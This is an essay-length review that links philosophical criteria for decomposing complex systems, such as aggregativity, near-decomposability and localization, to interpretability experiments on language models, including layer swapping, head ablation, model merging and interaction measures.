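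Critics of complex localization often overstate what it requires. A subtask can involve several separate places, the same part can serve many tasks, and the steps need not form a linear sequence. However, Ylikoski requires that researchers be able to understand each part's function in isolation, which becomes harder as the parts become more integrated.

Research on fermentation, one of the cases in *Discovering Complexity*, went through all these stages. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists later replaced zymase with a series of reactions, most of which have their own enzyme. Some early reactions use up ATP, a molecule that supplies energy, and later reactions make it, so the early reactions depend on the later ones. One can still say which reaction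 each enzyme speeds up, but to predict how fast the yeast ferments, one has to consider the reactions together.

In some systems, subtasks may not correspond to parts. Bechtel recounts that Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of pigeons' brains in the 1820s, found no separate regions for perception, memory or problem solving within the cerebrum. The loss of function depended on how much he removed. Paul Broca's localization of speech in 1861 and later successes showed that this could not be true of the whole cortex, but in 1950 Karl Lashley still held that memory depended on large areas in which only the amount of tissue mattered.

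In one respect, such a view is close to treating the brain as the sum of its parts, although people often describe it as the opposite. If only the amount of tissue matters, the pieces are interchangeable, and removing some of them changes performance in degree but not in kind, much as Wimsatt's conditions require. A capacity spread over a whole system may therefore be more nearly aggregative than one that depends on a few specialized parts working together.

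### Explanations that use neither strategy

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue against the claim that all explanation in biology is mechanistic, which means that it accounts for what a system does by its parts, their operations and their organization. They argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience, which studies large networks in the brain, already contains explanations that fit neither strategy. They conclude that philosophers of mechanism must either broaden their concept of mechanistic explanation or accept that it has counterexamples.

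The explanations they have in mind rely on the shape of a whole network and on how its activity changes over time. One such shape is the *small-world network*, in which the neighbours of a typical unit are mostly connected to one another, but a few long-range connections keep the path between any two units short. Bechtel argues that brains have this organization, and that it fits Simon's picture poorly. Local clusters do specialize, but activity elsewhere keeps changing what they do. The visual system also has as many connections running backwards through the supposed stages of processing as running forwards.

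Bechtel nevertheless keeps localization, as long as researchers describe what each region does in relation to the rest of the network. A follow-up to the 2013 paper, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, anticipates this kind of reply and argues that if mechanists give up localization and decomposition as criteria, little may remain to distinguish mechanistic explanations from other causal explanations.

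The philosopher Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, thinks the argument attacks only an especially strict idea of decomposition, which he calls *atomism*. According to atomism, one can state a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and these fixed functions explain what the whole does. Burnston agrees that brains are not like this. He proposes a *contextualist* form of decomposition, which requires that researchers be able to specify which function a part performs in a given context, and that parts differ in how their functions vary across contexts.

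His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists have usually described as representing motion. About 94% of its cells also respond selectively to depth, and electrically stimulating the area affects animals' judgements of distance. Dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part would not save the old description, because the same cells do both. This does not mean that MT has no function, or that it does the same thing as every other visual area.

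Burnston also describes an experiment by Canolty and colleagues on monkeys' motor cortex. In one task, the monkeys reached for a target. In the other, they controlled a computer cursor through an electrode placed over the same cells. The relation between each cell's firing and the background electrical rhythm differed between the tasks, and the pattern for each task was repeatable. The cells' function changed with the task, but researchers could specify it for each one.

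He answers the argument from networks with studies of memory. People learned their way around a virtual neighbourhood, then answered questions about either which shops were close together or the order in which they had visited them. The researchers measured how central each brain area was to the network, which is the kind of global description that critics of decomposition prefer. The medial temporal lobe was the most central in both tasks. Prefrontal areas were more central for questions about order, and parietal areas for questions about distance. The researchers used these results to propose different roles for different areas, so the network measures helped them decompose the system.

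These cases show that complexity alone does not rule out decomposition, which is all that Burnston claims. They don't show that every system is decomposable, and he concedes that most of the studies he cites are correlational. His view also risks being too easy to satisfy, because if a part may have a new function in every context, a researcher can rescue any failed localization by adding another context. A functional description becomes informative when it applies to contexts that researchers didn't use to derive it. MT meets this standard to some extent, since it represents depth in both moving and stationary objects.

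*Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024) describes a similar practice among cell biologists, who define their molecular explanations in relation to the cell. The same caution applies to language models. If ablating an attention head worsens a model's answers to one set of prompts, that is evidence of what the head does on prompts of that kind. The head may do something quite different on other prompts, and further experiments would be needed to find out.

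### How the criteria combine

Wimsatt's oscillator is not aggregative, but each part's role is easy to describe. The capacitor stores charge. The coil keeps the current flowing once the capacitor is empty, which recharges the capacitor in the opposite direction, and the resistor turns some of the energy into heat. Complex localization succeeds here, but direct localization fails because no part oscillates by itself.

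The oscillator is not nearly decomposable either, with the coil and the capacitor as the groups. When the resistance is small, the current in the coil changes almost entirely because of the voltage across the capacitor, and that voltage changes because of the current, so nearly all the interaction is between the two parts. Localization works anyway because each part follows the same rule in the circuit as it does on its own. Ylikoski's requirement that parts make sense in isolation therefore differs from Simon's requirement that they interact weakly.

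So finding specialized attention heads in a language model would not show that their contributions add up, and finding strong interactions among heads would not show that they have no functions of their own. All eight combinations of the criteria can occur. In the table, a property counts as localizable if one can assign it, or the steps that produce it, to particular parts rather than to all of them alike.

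| Aggregative | Nearly decomposable | Localizable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The total weight of two parcels, one full of lead and the other full of feathers |
| Yes | Yes | No | The final temperature of Simon's building, to which every cubicle contributes equally |
| Yes | No | Yes | The weight of a taut net with a heavy lead sinker, where a tug on any cord moves all the others |
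| Yes | No | No | The weight of the same net without the sinker |
| No | Yes | Yes | The making of a bicycle in two workshops, each with its own steps, linked by one delivery a day |
| No | Yes | No | The spread of flu through two villages with little traffic between them, which depends on who meets whom |
| No | No | Yes | The oscillation of Wimsatt's circuit |
| No | No | No | A stop-and-go jam on a crowded ring road, where every driver reacts to the car in front |

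## How the conditions become measurements on a language model

To find out which of these combinations fits a capability, researchers have to turn the criteria into experiments on a trained model. Each experiment needs something to change, something to measure before and after the change, and a result that counts as passing. Wimsatt's four conditions translate roughly as follows, where "the same" means within a tolerance the researcher sets in advance.

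| Condition | What the researcher does | What she measures | Result that counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Exchanges two layers, or moves a head to another layer | The score before and after | The score stays the same, whichever parts she moves |
| Size | Removes or adds layers or heads one at a time, without retraining | The score after each step | Each step changes the score about as much as the earlier steps would predict |
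| Regrouping | Ablates the same parts in different groupings, or merges models | The sum of the groups' effects | The sum is the same for every grouping |
| No interaction | Ablates two parts separately and then together | The joint effect | The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects |

Ideally, the score comes from a test of the capability itself, but many published experiments use a more general measure. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At a perplexity of 6, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. *KL divergence* measures how far a change to the model shifts its predicted probabilities, with 0 meaning no shift. Both are averages over many kinds of text, so a rearrangement could destroy a capability that few of those texts require while barely affecting either measure.

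### Changing the order of the parts

Rearranging a network by shuffling the neurons in a layer tests nothing if each neuron keeps its input and output weights, because every connection stays the same and only the numbering changes. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) sets out the algebra, in which the reordering on one side of a layer cancels the reordering on the other. Attention heads within a layer behave the same way. The layer adds up their outputs, so exchanging two heads only changes the order of the terms in a sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows.

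A real test has to change which parts feed into which. Layers are convenient for this because they all have the same shape and share one stream. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes two ways to do this. In an *interchange*, two layers swap places and both still run. In a *replacement*, a copy of one layer overwrites the other, so one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange changes only the order, while replacement tests whether the two layers are equivalent.

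Garcia tried replacement on all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. In 98 pairs, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, which means the tokens the original model favoured lost roughly a tenth of their probability. Nearly all the pairs with the lowest divergence were among layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2, a drastic change. Interchange did no more damage than replacement for any pair in any model Garcia tested, and in Llama-3.1-8B, exchanging layers 25 and 26 gave a divergence of only 0.001.

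Those experiments involve two layers at a time. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) changed whole stretches of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised its perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. They call the effect surprisingly small, and it is for anyone who expects each layer to build on the one before, but it is still an increase of 47%. Shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more harm.

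They also ran layers in parallel, giving every layer in a stretch the same input and adding up the outputs. Perplexity would stay the same if later layers in the stretch did not need the output of earlier ones. For layers 17 to 27, it rose to 9.3. When they ran only neighbouring pairs in parallel, they could cover layers 4 to 29 before perplexity reached 9.1. The middle layers of this model therefore seem to depend only weakly on their immediate neighbours, and more on what has accumulated over a longer stretch. A version that produced output about 20% faster kept 95% to 99% of the original accuracy on the benchmarks.

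Other transformers are more sensitive to the order of their layers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling the layers reduced average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them reduced it to 0.682. The original order was better than the shuffled one on 58 of 60 datasets.

### Removing, regrouping and merging

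The size condition is easier to test by removing layers than by adding them. In Garcia's experiments on Qwen3-8B, removing layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5% and removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%, so the effect depends heavily on the layer.

The effect of removing layers also depends on the capability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' summaries of news articles mostly stayed about as good, but their scores on programming problems and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell sharply when certain layers were missing. Removing a quarter of the layers cut Llama's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9% and Qwen's from 89.4% to 2.1%.

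All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates such falls, just as it exaggerates jumps in performance as models grow. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still substantially reduced accuracy, so the removals did impair the model's arithmetic.

Further training on GSM8K brought Llama's score back up to 51.5% and Qwen's to 65.2%. The size condition applies to the scores before this training, because training changes the remaining parts. A fall from 79.3% to 0.9% is hard to describe as only a change in amount.

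Garcia's figures for GPT-2 Medium also allow a small test of regrouping. An aggregative property would give the same total however the layers are grouped. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raises perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17.0%. Removing layers 5 and 15 as a group raises it by 11.8%, and adding the 6.5% for layer 13 gives 18.3%. Removing all three together raises it by 22.3%.

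Model merging applies the idea to a different kind of part. Developers often train copies of one model further on different tasks, which is known as fine-tuning. Subtracting the original weights from a fine-tuned copy leaves the change that the training made, and one can add several such changes to the original:

merged weights = original weights + change for task 1 + change for task 2 + …

Merging models adds up their weight changes by construction but may not add up their capabilities. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialist models at a time, using five methods. When they averaged the specialists made from Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a yes-or-no task about what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 84.5%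 to 12.7%, far below guessing. The task predicted the loss of accuracy much better than the merging method did, and conflicts between the weight changes hardly predicted it.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged up to twelve publicly available versions of each of four models. Of the six merging methods tested, only simple addition reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1% across 16 benchmarks.

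These results are weaker evidence of interaction than they seem. Averaging eight changes shrinks each to an eighth of its size, so performance on a task may be worse because of dilution even if the changes don't interfere. A small overall gain also shows little unless one knows what gain to expect without interaction.

### The interaction between two parts

For two parts A and B, that expectation leads to a simple formula:

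interaction = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

Y is the model's performance, and "A only" means that A works and B does not. The rest of the model usually keeps running throughout. The formula compares how much A adds when B works with how much A adds when B does not. Three simple cases show what the result means:

| Case | Y(both) | Y(A only) | Y(B only) | Y(neither) | Interaction |
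|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part contributes half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The task requires both parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Someone who ablated only one part at a time would never measure Y(neither) and could easily misread the last two rows. When either part is enough, ablating one leaves the capability intact, so both parts appear irrelevant. When the task requires both, ablating either one destroys the whole capability, so the two parts appear to account for 200% of it.

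The sign of the interaction reverses in papers that measure damage instead of performance. When either part is enough, removing A or B alone does no damage and removing both does damage of 1, so the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages is +1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses both conventions. It measures a component's interaction with the rest of the model in performance, so redundancy is negative, but interactions among several components in damage, so redundancy is positive.

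The same formula works for activation patching, with the component's output on another prompt in place of zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the product of how far the other prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, but it is also close to zero when the two prompts are nearly identical, whatever the later layers do. A researcher who compares prompts that differ only in "he" and "she" may therefore find no interaction between parts that interact strongly on other prompts.

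### More than two parts

With three parts, there can be an interaction that no pair shows. The general formula, known as a Möbius sum, takes every subset T of a set of parts S:

I(S) = sum over all T in S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × Y(T)

Here Y(T) is the performance when only the parts in T work, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts. For two parts this is the formula above. For three it becomes:

I(ABC) = Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(none)

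Each term is the joint performance left over after accounting for all the smaller subsets. The terms for every subset, including the empty one, add up to the performance of the whole.

Testing every subset is difficult because the number of subsets doubles with each added part. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets and 26 parts have about 67 million. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use for such experiments, has 144 attention heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. Testing only pairs would reduce this to 10,296 combinations but could miss important interactions.

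*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of three binary digits are 1. Suppose parts A, B and C each pass on one digit. If random digits replace one or more of these, the model is right half the time, so Y is 0.5. With all three parts working, Y is 1. When C is out of action, the interaction between A and B is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the same is true of the other pairs when the third part is out. When C is working, the interaction between A and B is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. The three-way term is the difference between these two values, 0.5. A reported interaction between two parts therefore means little unless one knows whether the other parts were working.

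A single signed number can also hide interactions. If a head duplicates the work of one head and depends on another, the negative and positive interactions could cancel. Aghilar and colleagues instead record how much a part adds to every possible subset of the other parts. The smallest gain is its unique share. The gain when it works alone, minus the smallest gain, is its redundant share, and the largest gain minus the gain alone is its synergistic share. In the table above, the part that contributes half has a unique share of 0.5, the part that is enough by itself has a redundant share of 1, and the part that needs its partner has a synergistic share of 1. This method avoids the cancellation but still requires measuring performance for every subset.

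Gong and colleagues measure only how a component interacts with a particular group, but their method takes less compute, with just a few runs per component. They ablate the component once with the group intact and once with the group removed. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of the interactions of every order between the component and the group. The method doesn't separate pairwise interactions from those involving larger combinations.

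### The choice of scale

As with the chain of amplifiers, whether two parts interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the odds that a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one are 1 to 1 when neither part works, and each part triples the odds. The odds are then 3 with one part and 9 with both. In raw odds, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. In logarithms to base 3, these odds become 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

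The scores a language model gives to possible next tokens, called *logits*, are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so they provide a natural logarithmic scale. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) use this scale to give model merging the baseline it lacked. They add the logits of two fine-tuned models, subtract those of the original model, and compare the result with the merged model's predictions. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, as in the example with the odds.

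Zhu and colleagues express the mismatch as a percentage of the merged model's total change from the original. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this percentage was 6.0 points higher on coding prompts for code and safety training than for code and mathematics training. On mathematics prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points. The difference also depended on the prompt format. It was 6.9 points on a set of public coding prompts, but fell to 0.3 when they put the same prompts into the instruction template from the fine-tuning. In a chat template not used in the fine-tuning, it was 12.5. Two capabilities could therefore appear additive in the format that developers normally test but not in another.

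Changing the scale does not remove every interaction. If either part is enough, or if the task requires both, the sign of the interaction stays the same on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The three layers of GPT-2 Medium are an intermediate case. Multiplying their separate effects on perplexity, which is the same as adding logarithms, predicts a rise of 18.0%, while adding the effects predicts 17.0%. The measured rise was 22.3%, so most of the excess remains on either scale. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could make some interactions disappear, so it is better to choose it beforehand.

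### Indirect object identification

Much of the research on interactions uses one small task. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The paper measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

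One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that appears to work this way. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Four others, the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John), pass this information to the *name movers* and make them attend less to "John". The three name movers, the main heads that produce the answer, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers do the opposite and make "Mary" a less likely output. It is unclear why.

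Wang and colleagues switched off (ablated) heads by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the name's identity. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers named the eight most influential of these the *backup name movers*. This is an example of self-repair, in which other components take over an ablated component's work without retraining. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

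### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The name movers also show why one experiment cannot establish that a group of parts is responsible for a capability. The group is *necessary* if ablating it destroys the capability, *sufficient* if the capability survives when everything else is ablated, and *specific* if ablating it harms this capability much more than others. In the earlier table, a part that is enough by itself is sufficient but not necessary, while a part that needs its partner is necessary but not sufficient. A part can also be necessary without being specific, as a computer's power supply is for every program. These three conditions test localization rather than aggregativity.

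Since any large ablation does some harm, tests of necessity need a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablate a random set of components of the same size and the same mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Sufficiency requires a different precaution. The test keeps a group of neurons and removes all the others in the same layers, so the group will seem sufficient if the model didn't need the others anyway. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a third ablation, which removes the group too, to check that the layers matter for the prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes that for a single component, it is harder to say what "all the others" should include.

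The circuit that Wang and colleagues found reached 87% of the full model's logit difference on its own, so it is largely sufficient. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so a test of sufficiency alone would not have revealed those heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after ablating the same heads in both. The two stayed close for most choices of heads, but for the worst choices they differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit evidently leaves out something that the model can use.

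Li and Subramani tested specificity on six tasks and five models. For each task, they compared the damage from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they found the circuits. Most of these circuits were necessary, but they shared many components, especially MLP blocks. When the circuits consisted of single neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points, but the neurons varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks.

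Indirect object identification was an exception, since ablating its neuron-level circuit did not change accuracy. That circuit could contain only MLP neurons, but the parts Wang and colleagues had found were all attention heads.

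## The view that a capability sits in a few identifiable components

Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks usually harms other tasks almost as much, which seems to count against localization. However, its defenders usually make a narrower claim. They accept that solving a mathematics problem takes most of the network, but hold that a few components matter far more for mathematics than for anything else. Removing those components should then destroy the model's mathematical ability and leave its other capabilities nearly intact.

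Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, argue that the concentration of capabilities in a few components is "a general organizational principle of Transformer language models". Their best evidence is that removing five well-chosen attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, reduced its mathematical ability by about half. If all the heads contributed equally, removing five would have reduced it by about half a percent.

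There is also a theoretical reason to expect specialized heads. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) study a toy model with three heads and three input features, in which every head can use every feature. They prove that if training starts from very small random weights, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. Roughly, a head's response to a feature is a product of several weights, so it grows faster the larger it already is, and the head that starts ahead ends up with nearly all of the feature. The toy model keeps the features separate by design, so a real language model may behave differently.

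### Five heads out of a thousand

The obvious way to find the important heads is to ablate each one, keep the most damaging head switched off, and repeat. For five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 5,120 tests of the model. Bair and colleagues needed only 100. In each test, they ablated a random set of about 20 heads and measured accuracy on the same 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K. They balanced the sets so that each head was off about twice in total. They then fitted this equation:

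accuracy = baseline + (sum of x for every head that is off) + error

Bair and colleagues estimated how much ablating each of the 1,024 heads would change the model's accuracy. They had only 100 measurements, so ordinary regression had no unique solution. They instead used the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large estimates and sets many of them to zero. This works well if only a few heads matter. They then ablated the five heads with the largest estimated drops in accuracy and tested the model on the full datasets.

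They repeated this for six models and for several capabilities, including writing short programs (tested with MBPP). The table gives accuracy before the ablation and the average loss in percentage points. The general tests are four benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K before | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on general tests | MBPP before | Loss on MBPP | Loss on general tests |
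|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 1.8 |

Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B cost only 6.0 points on GSM8K. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn that setting outputs to zero can harm a model simply because it rarely encounters zeros (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). Bair and colleagues checked for this by using each head's average output instead, and the loss was still 36.3 points.

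In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads also mattered beyond the dataset used to find them. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered the model's score on a separate set of plain sums by 60.2 points. In the 1B model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered that score by only 2 points, so there the heads may support something specific to GSM8K, such as its word problems.

Scores on some general tests fell by more than the averages. Ablating the code heads in Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 80.4% to 71.3%. The mathematics results also don't clearly support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localize capabilities more strongly. The GSM8K loss was 52% of the original score in the 8B Llama model, 62% in the 3B and 69% in the 1B.

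They applied the same method to rhyming and swearing. Rhyming accuracy fell by 17 to 33 points, and the number of swear words fell by 22% to 80%. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, half of which were also used to select the heads. Because the test counts swear words in the output, a model that had started to refuse such requests would seem to have lost the ability.

### What the regression assumes

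The equation adds up the effects of the ablated heads and treats any interaction between them as error. Bair and colleagues acknowledge this and claim approximate additivity only for the few heads that matter most. Their results support the claim for those heads but hardly test it for the others. When each head is ablated in two of 100 tests, any given pair has only about a 4% chance of ever being ablated together. So if either of two heads is enough for a task, the method will almost always miss both.

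A comparison of two search methods suggests where the effects of removing attention heads stop adding up. One search ranked the heads by their individual effects and removed the top five. A slower search chose each new head after removing the ones already chosen. If the effects added up, both would choose the same five heads. For GSM8K, they agreed on the two most damaging heads but chose two of the other three differently, and the slower search caused a larger loss, 55.4 points instead of 47.9. For swearing, the slower search caused a loss of 87.5%, compared with 59.9% for the faster one.

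The two searches agreed on two heads, head 21 in layer 16 (L16H21) and head 13 in layer 15 (L15H13). Ablating just these two lowers Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about 35 points, most of the drop from ablating all five. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that these heads matter for arithmetic.

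After the first few heads, each further ablation has less effect, and the choice of heads becomes unreliable. With 100 tests, the regression found on average only one of the two heads whose ablation does the most damage, and a third of the top five. Bair and colleagues regard five as a deliberate overestimate that allows for such errors.

Other work suggests that interactions among heads aren't always negligible. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates them for Llama-3.1-8B on history questions and reports that they account for a much larger share of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Bair and colleagues didn't need to model interactions to find a damaging set of heads, but that is easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary set.

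Some attention heads make a model worse at a task. Nguyen and colleagues looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal would help, and tested them on questions they had not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four tests, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The researchers warn that their search could miss sets that help only when removed together, because it began by screening heads one at a time.

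Their toy model shows how such heads could arise. Suppose one task requires the model to ignore a feature and another requires it to give the feature a weight of a. Training on both tasks produces a weight of a/2, which leaves an average squared error of a²/4 on each. If the feature has a head to itself, which happens with probability 4/9, removing that head reduces the error on the first task to zero and raises it to a² on the second. Because the head hinders one task and helps the other, it has no single share in the model's performance.

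### Universal heads and question formats

Some of the heads the regression found were important for many tasks. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and removed them from the lists of task-specific heads. The low losses on general tests therefore result partly from this selection. These losses show that specialized heads exist, but not that every head important for mathematics is specialized.

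The universal heads are mostly in the first two layers. Ablating the head L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2% and on both programming tests to zero. When asked for various programs, the model kept writing one that checks whether a number is prime. Even this head is not strictly universal, since ablating it hardly changed rhyming and swearing.

Hazardous knowledge was much harder to localize. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the top five heads for each subject lowered the scores by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. Bair and colleagues searched only attention heads, so the knowledge could still be concentrated in the MLPs, where earlier researchers had located individual facts.

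In the smaller Llama models, ablating a single head was enough to make all this knowledge seem lost. Ablating L0H22 in the 1B model lowered its WMDP biology score from 56.5% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, also fell nearly to chance, and Bair and colleagues conclude that the head serves the question format. Its role may be narrower, because ablating it did not affect the score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The usual testing software scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter the model picks, and ARC by the probability the model assigns to each full answer, so the head may help match answers to letters. A developer who trusted the WMDP score alone might think that ablating this head had made the model safe.

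Bair and colleagues also tried the opposite experiment, keeping the task-specific heads and ablating most of the others. The model performed poorly. So the heads are necessary for the capability and fairly specific to it, but not sufficient.

### Double dissociation

Even a large loss confined to one task may not show that the damaged part is specific to that task. Suppose a brain injury impairs a patient's arithmetic but not her reading. The injured area may be specific to arithmetic, or it may support something both tasks use, such as attention, that arithmetic needs more of. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which a different injury impairs reading but not arithmetic. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

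*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof of why this is stronger evidence. Assume that both scores depend on a single resource and that having more of it never lowers either score. If arithmetic is worse after injury A than after injury B, injury A must have left less of the resource. If reading is better after injury A than after injury B, injury A must have left more. These conclusions contradict each other, so a single resource of this kind cannot explain both results.

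The figures for Llama-3.2-3B in the work of Bair and colleagues contain a double dissociation:

| Heads ablated | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| The five mathematics heads | 24.8% | 59.2% |
| L0H14 | 64.4% | 23.7% |

GSM8K is therefore not just the more fragile test. But L0H14 is another of the heads that seem to serve the question format, so this dissociation is probably not between mathematics and knowledge. The detailed tables omit how the mathematics heads affect code and how the code heads affect mathematics.

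A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) notes that a single process can produce one if increasing that process sometimes lowers a score. This may well happen in language models, since removing attention heads can raise accuracy. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can appear in artificial neural networks that have no separable modules.

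*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for artificial versions of the damage to Broca's and Wernicke's areas. The researchers trained a classifier on stories told by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They then ablated heads in a model until the classifier judged that its story showed the intended type of aphasia. This worked in 38 of 42 attempts across seven models. Some ablations produced broken grammar and others produced fluent nonsense, but the sets of heads behind the two kinds of failure overlapped well above chance. The effects also rarely carried over to another task.

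### Arithmetic and language

Some people with severe grammatical impairments can still calculate, which suggests that the brain handles language and arithmetic separately. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tests whether the same is true of five language models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its ten tasks are designed to separate the ability from the wording. In one task, the model calculates 2 × 1 + 3, and in another it does the same sum written in words. In a third, it only spells out the expression, without calculating it.

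For each task, they estimated how much patching each connection between components would change the answer, and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. On each prompt, the connections in the circuit worked normally, and all the others carried activations from a prompt with a different answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model does on the other prompt. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

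| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Choice of "he" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
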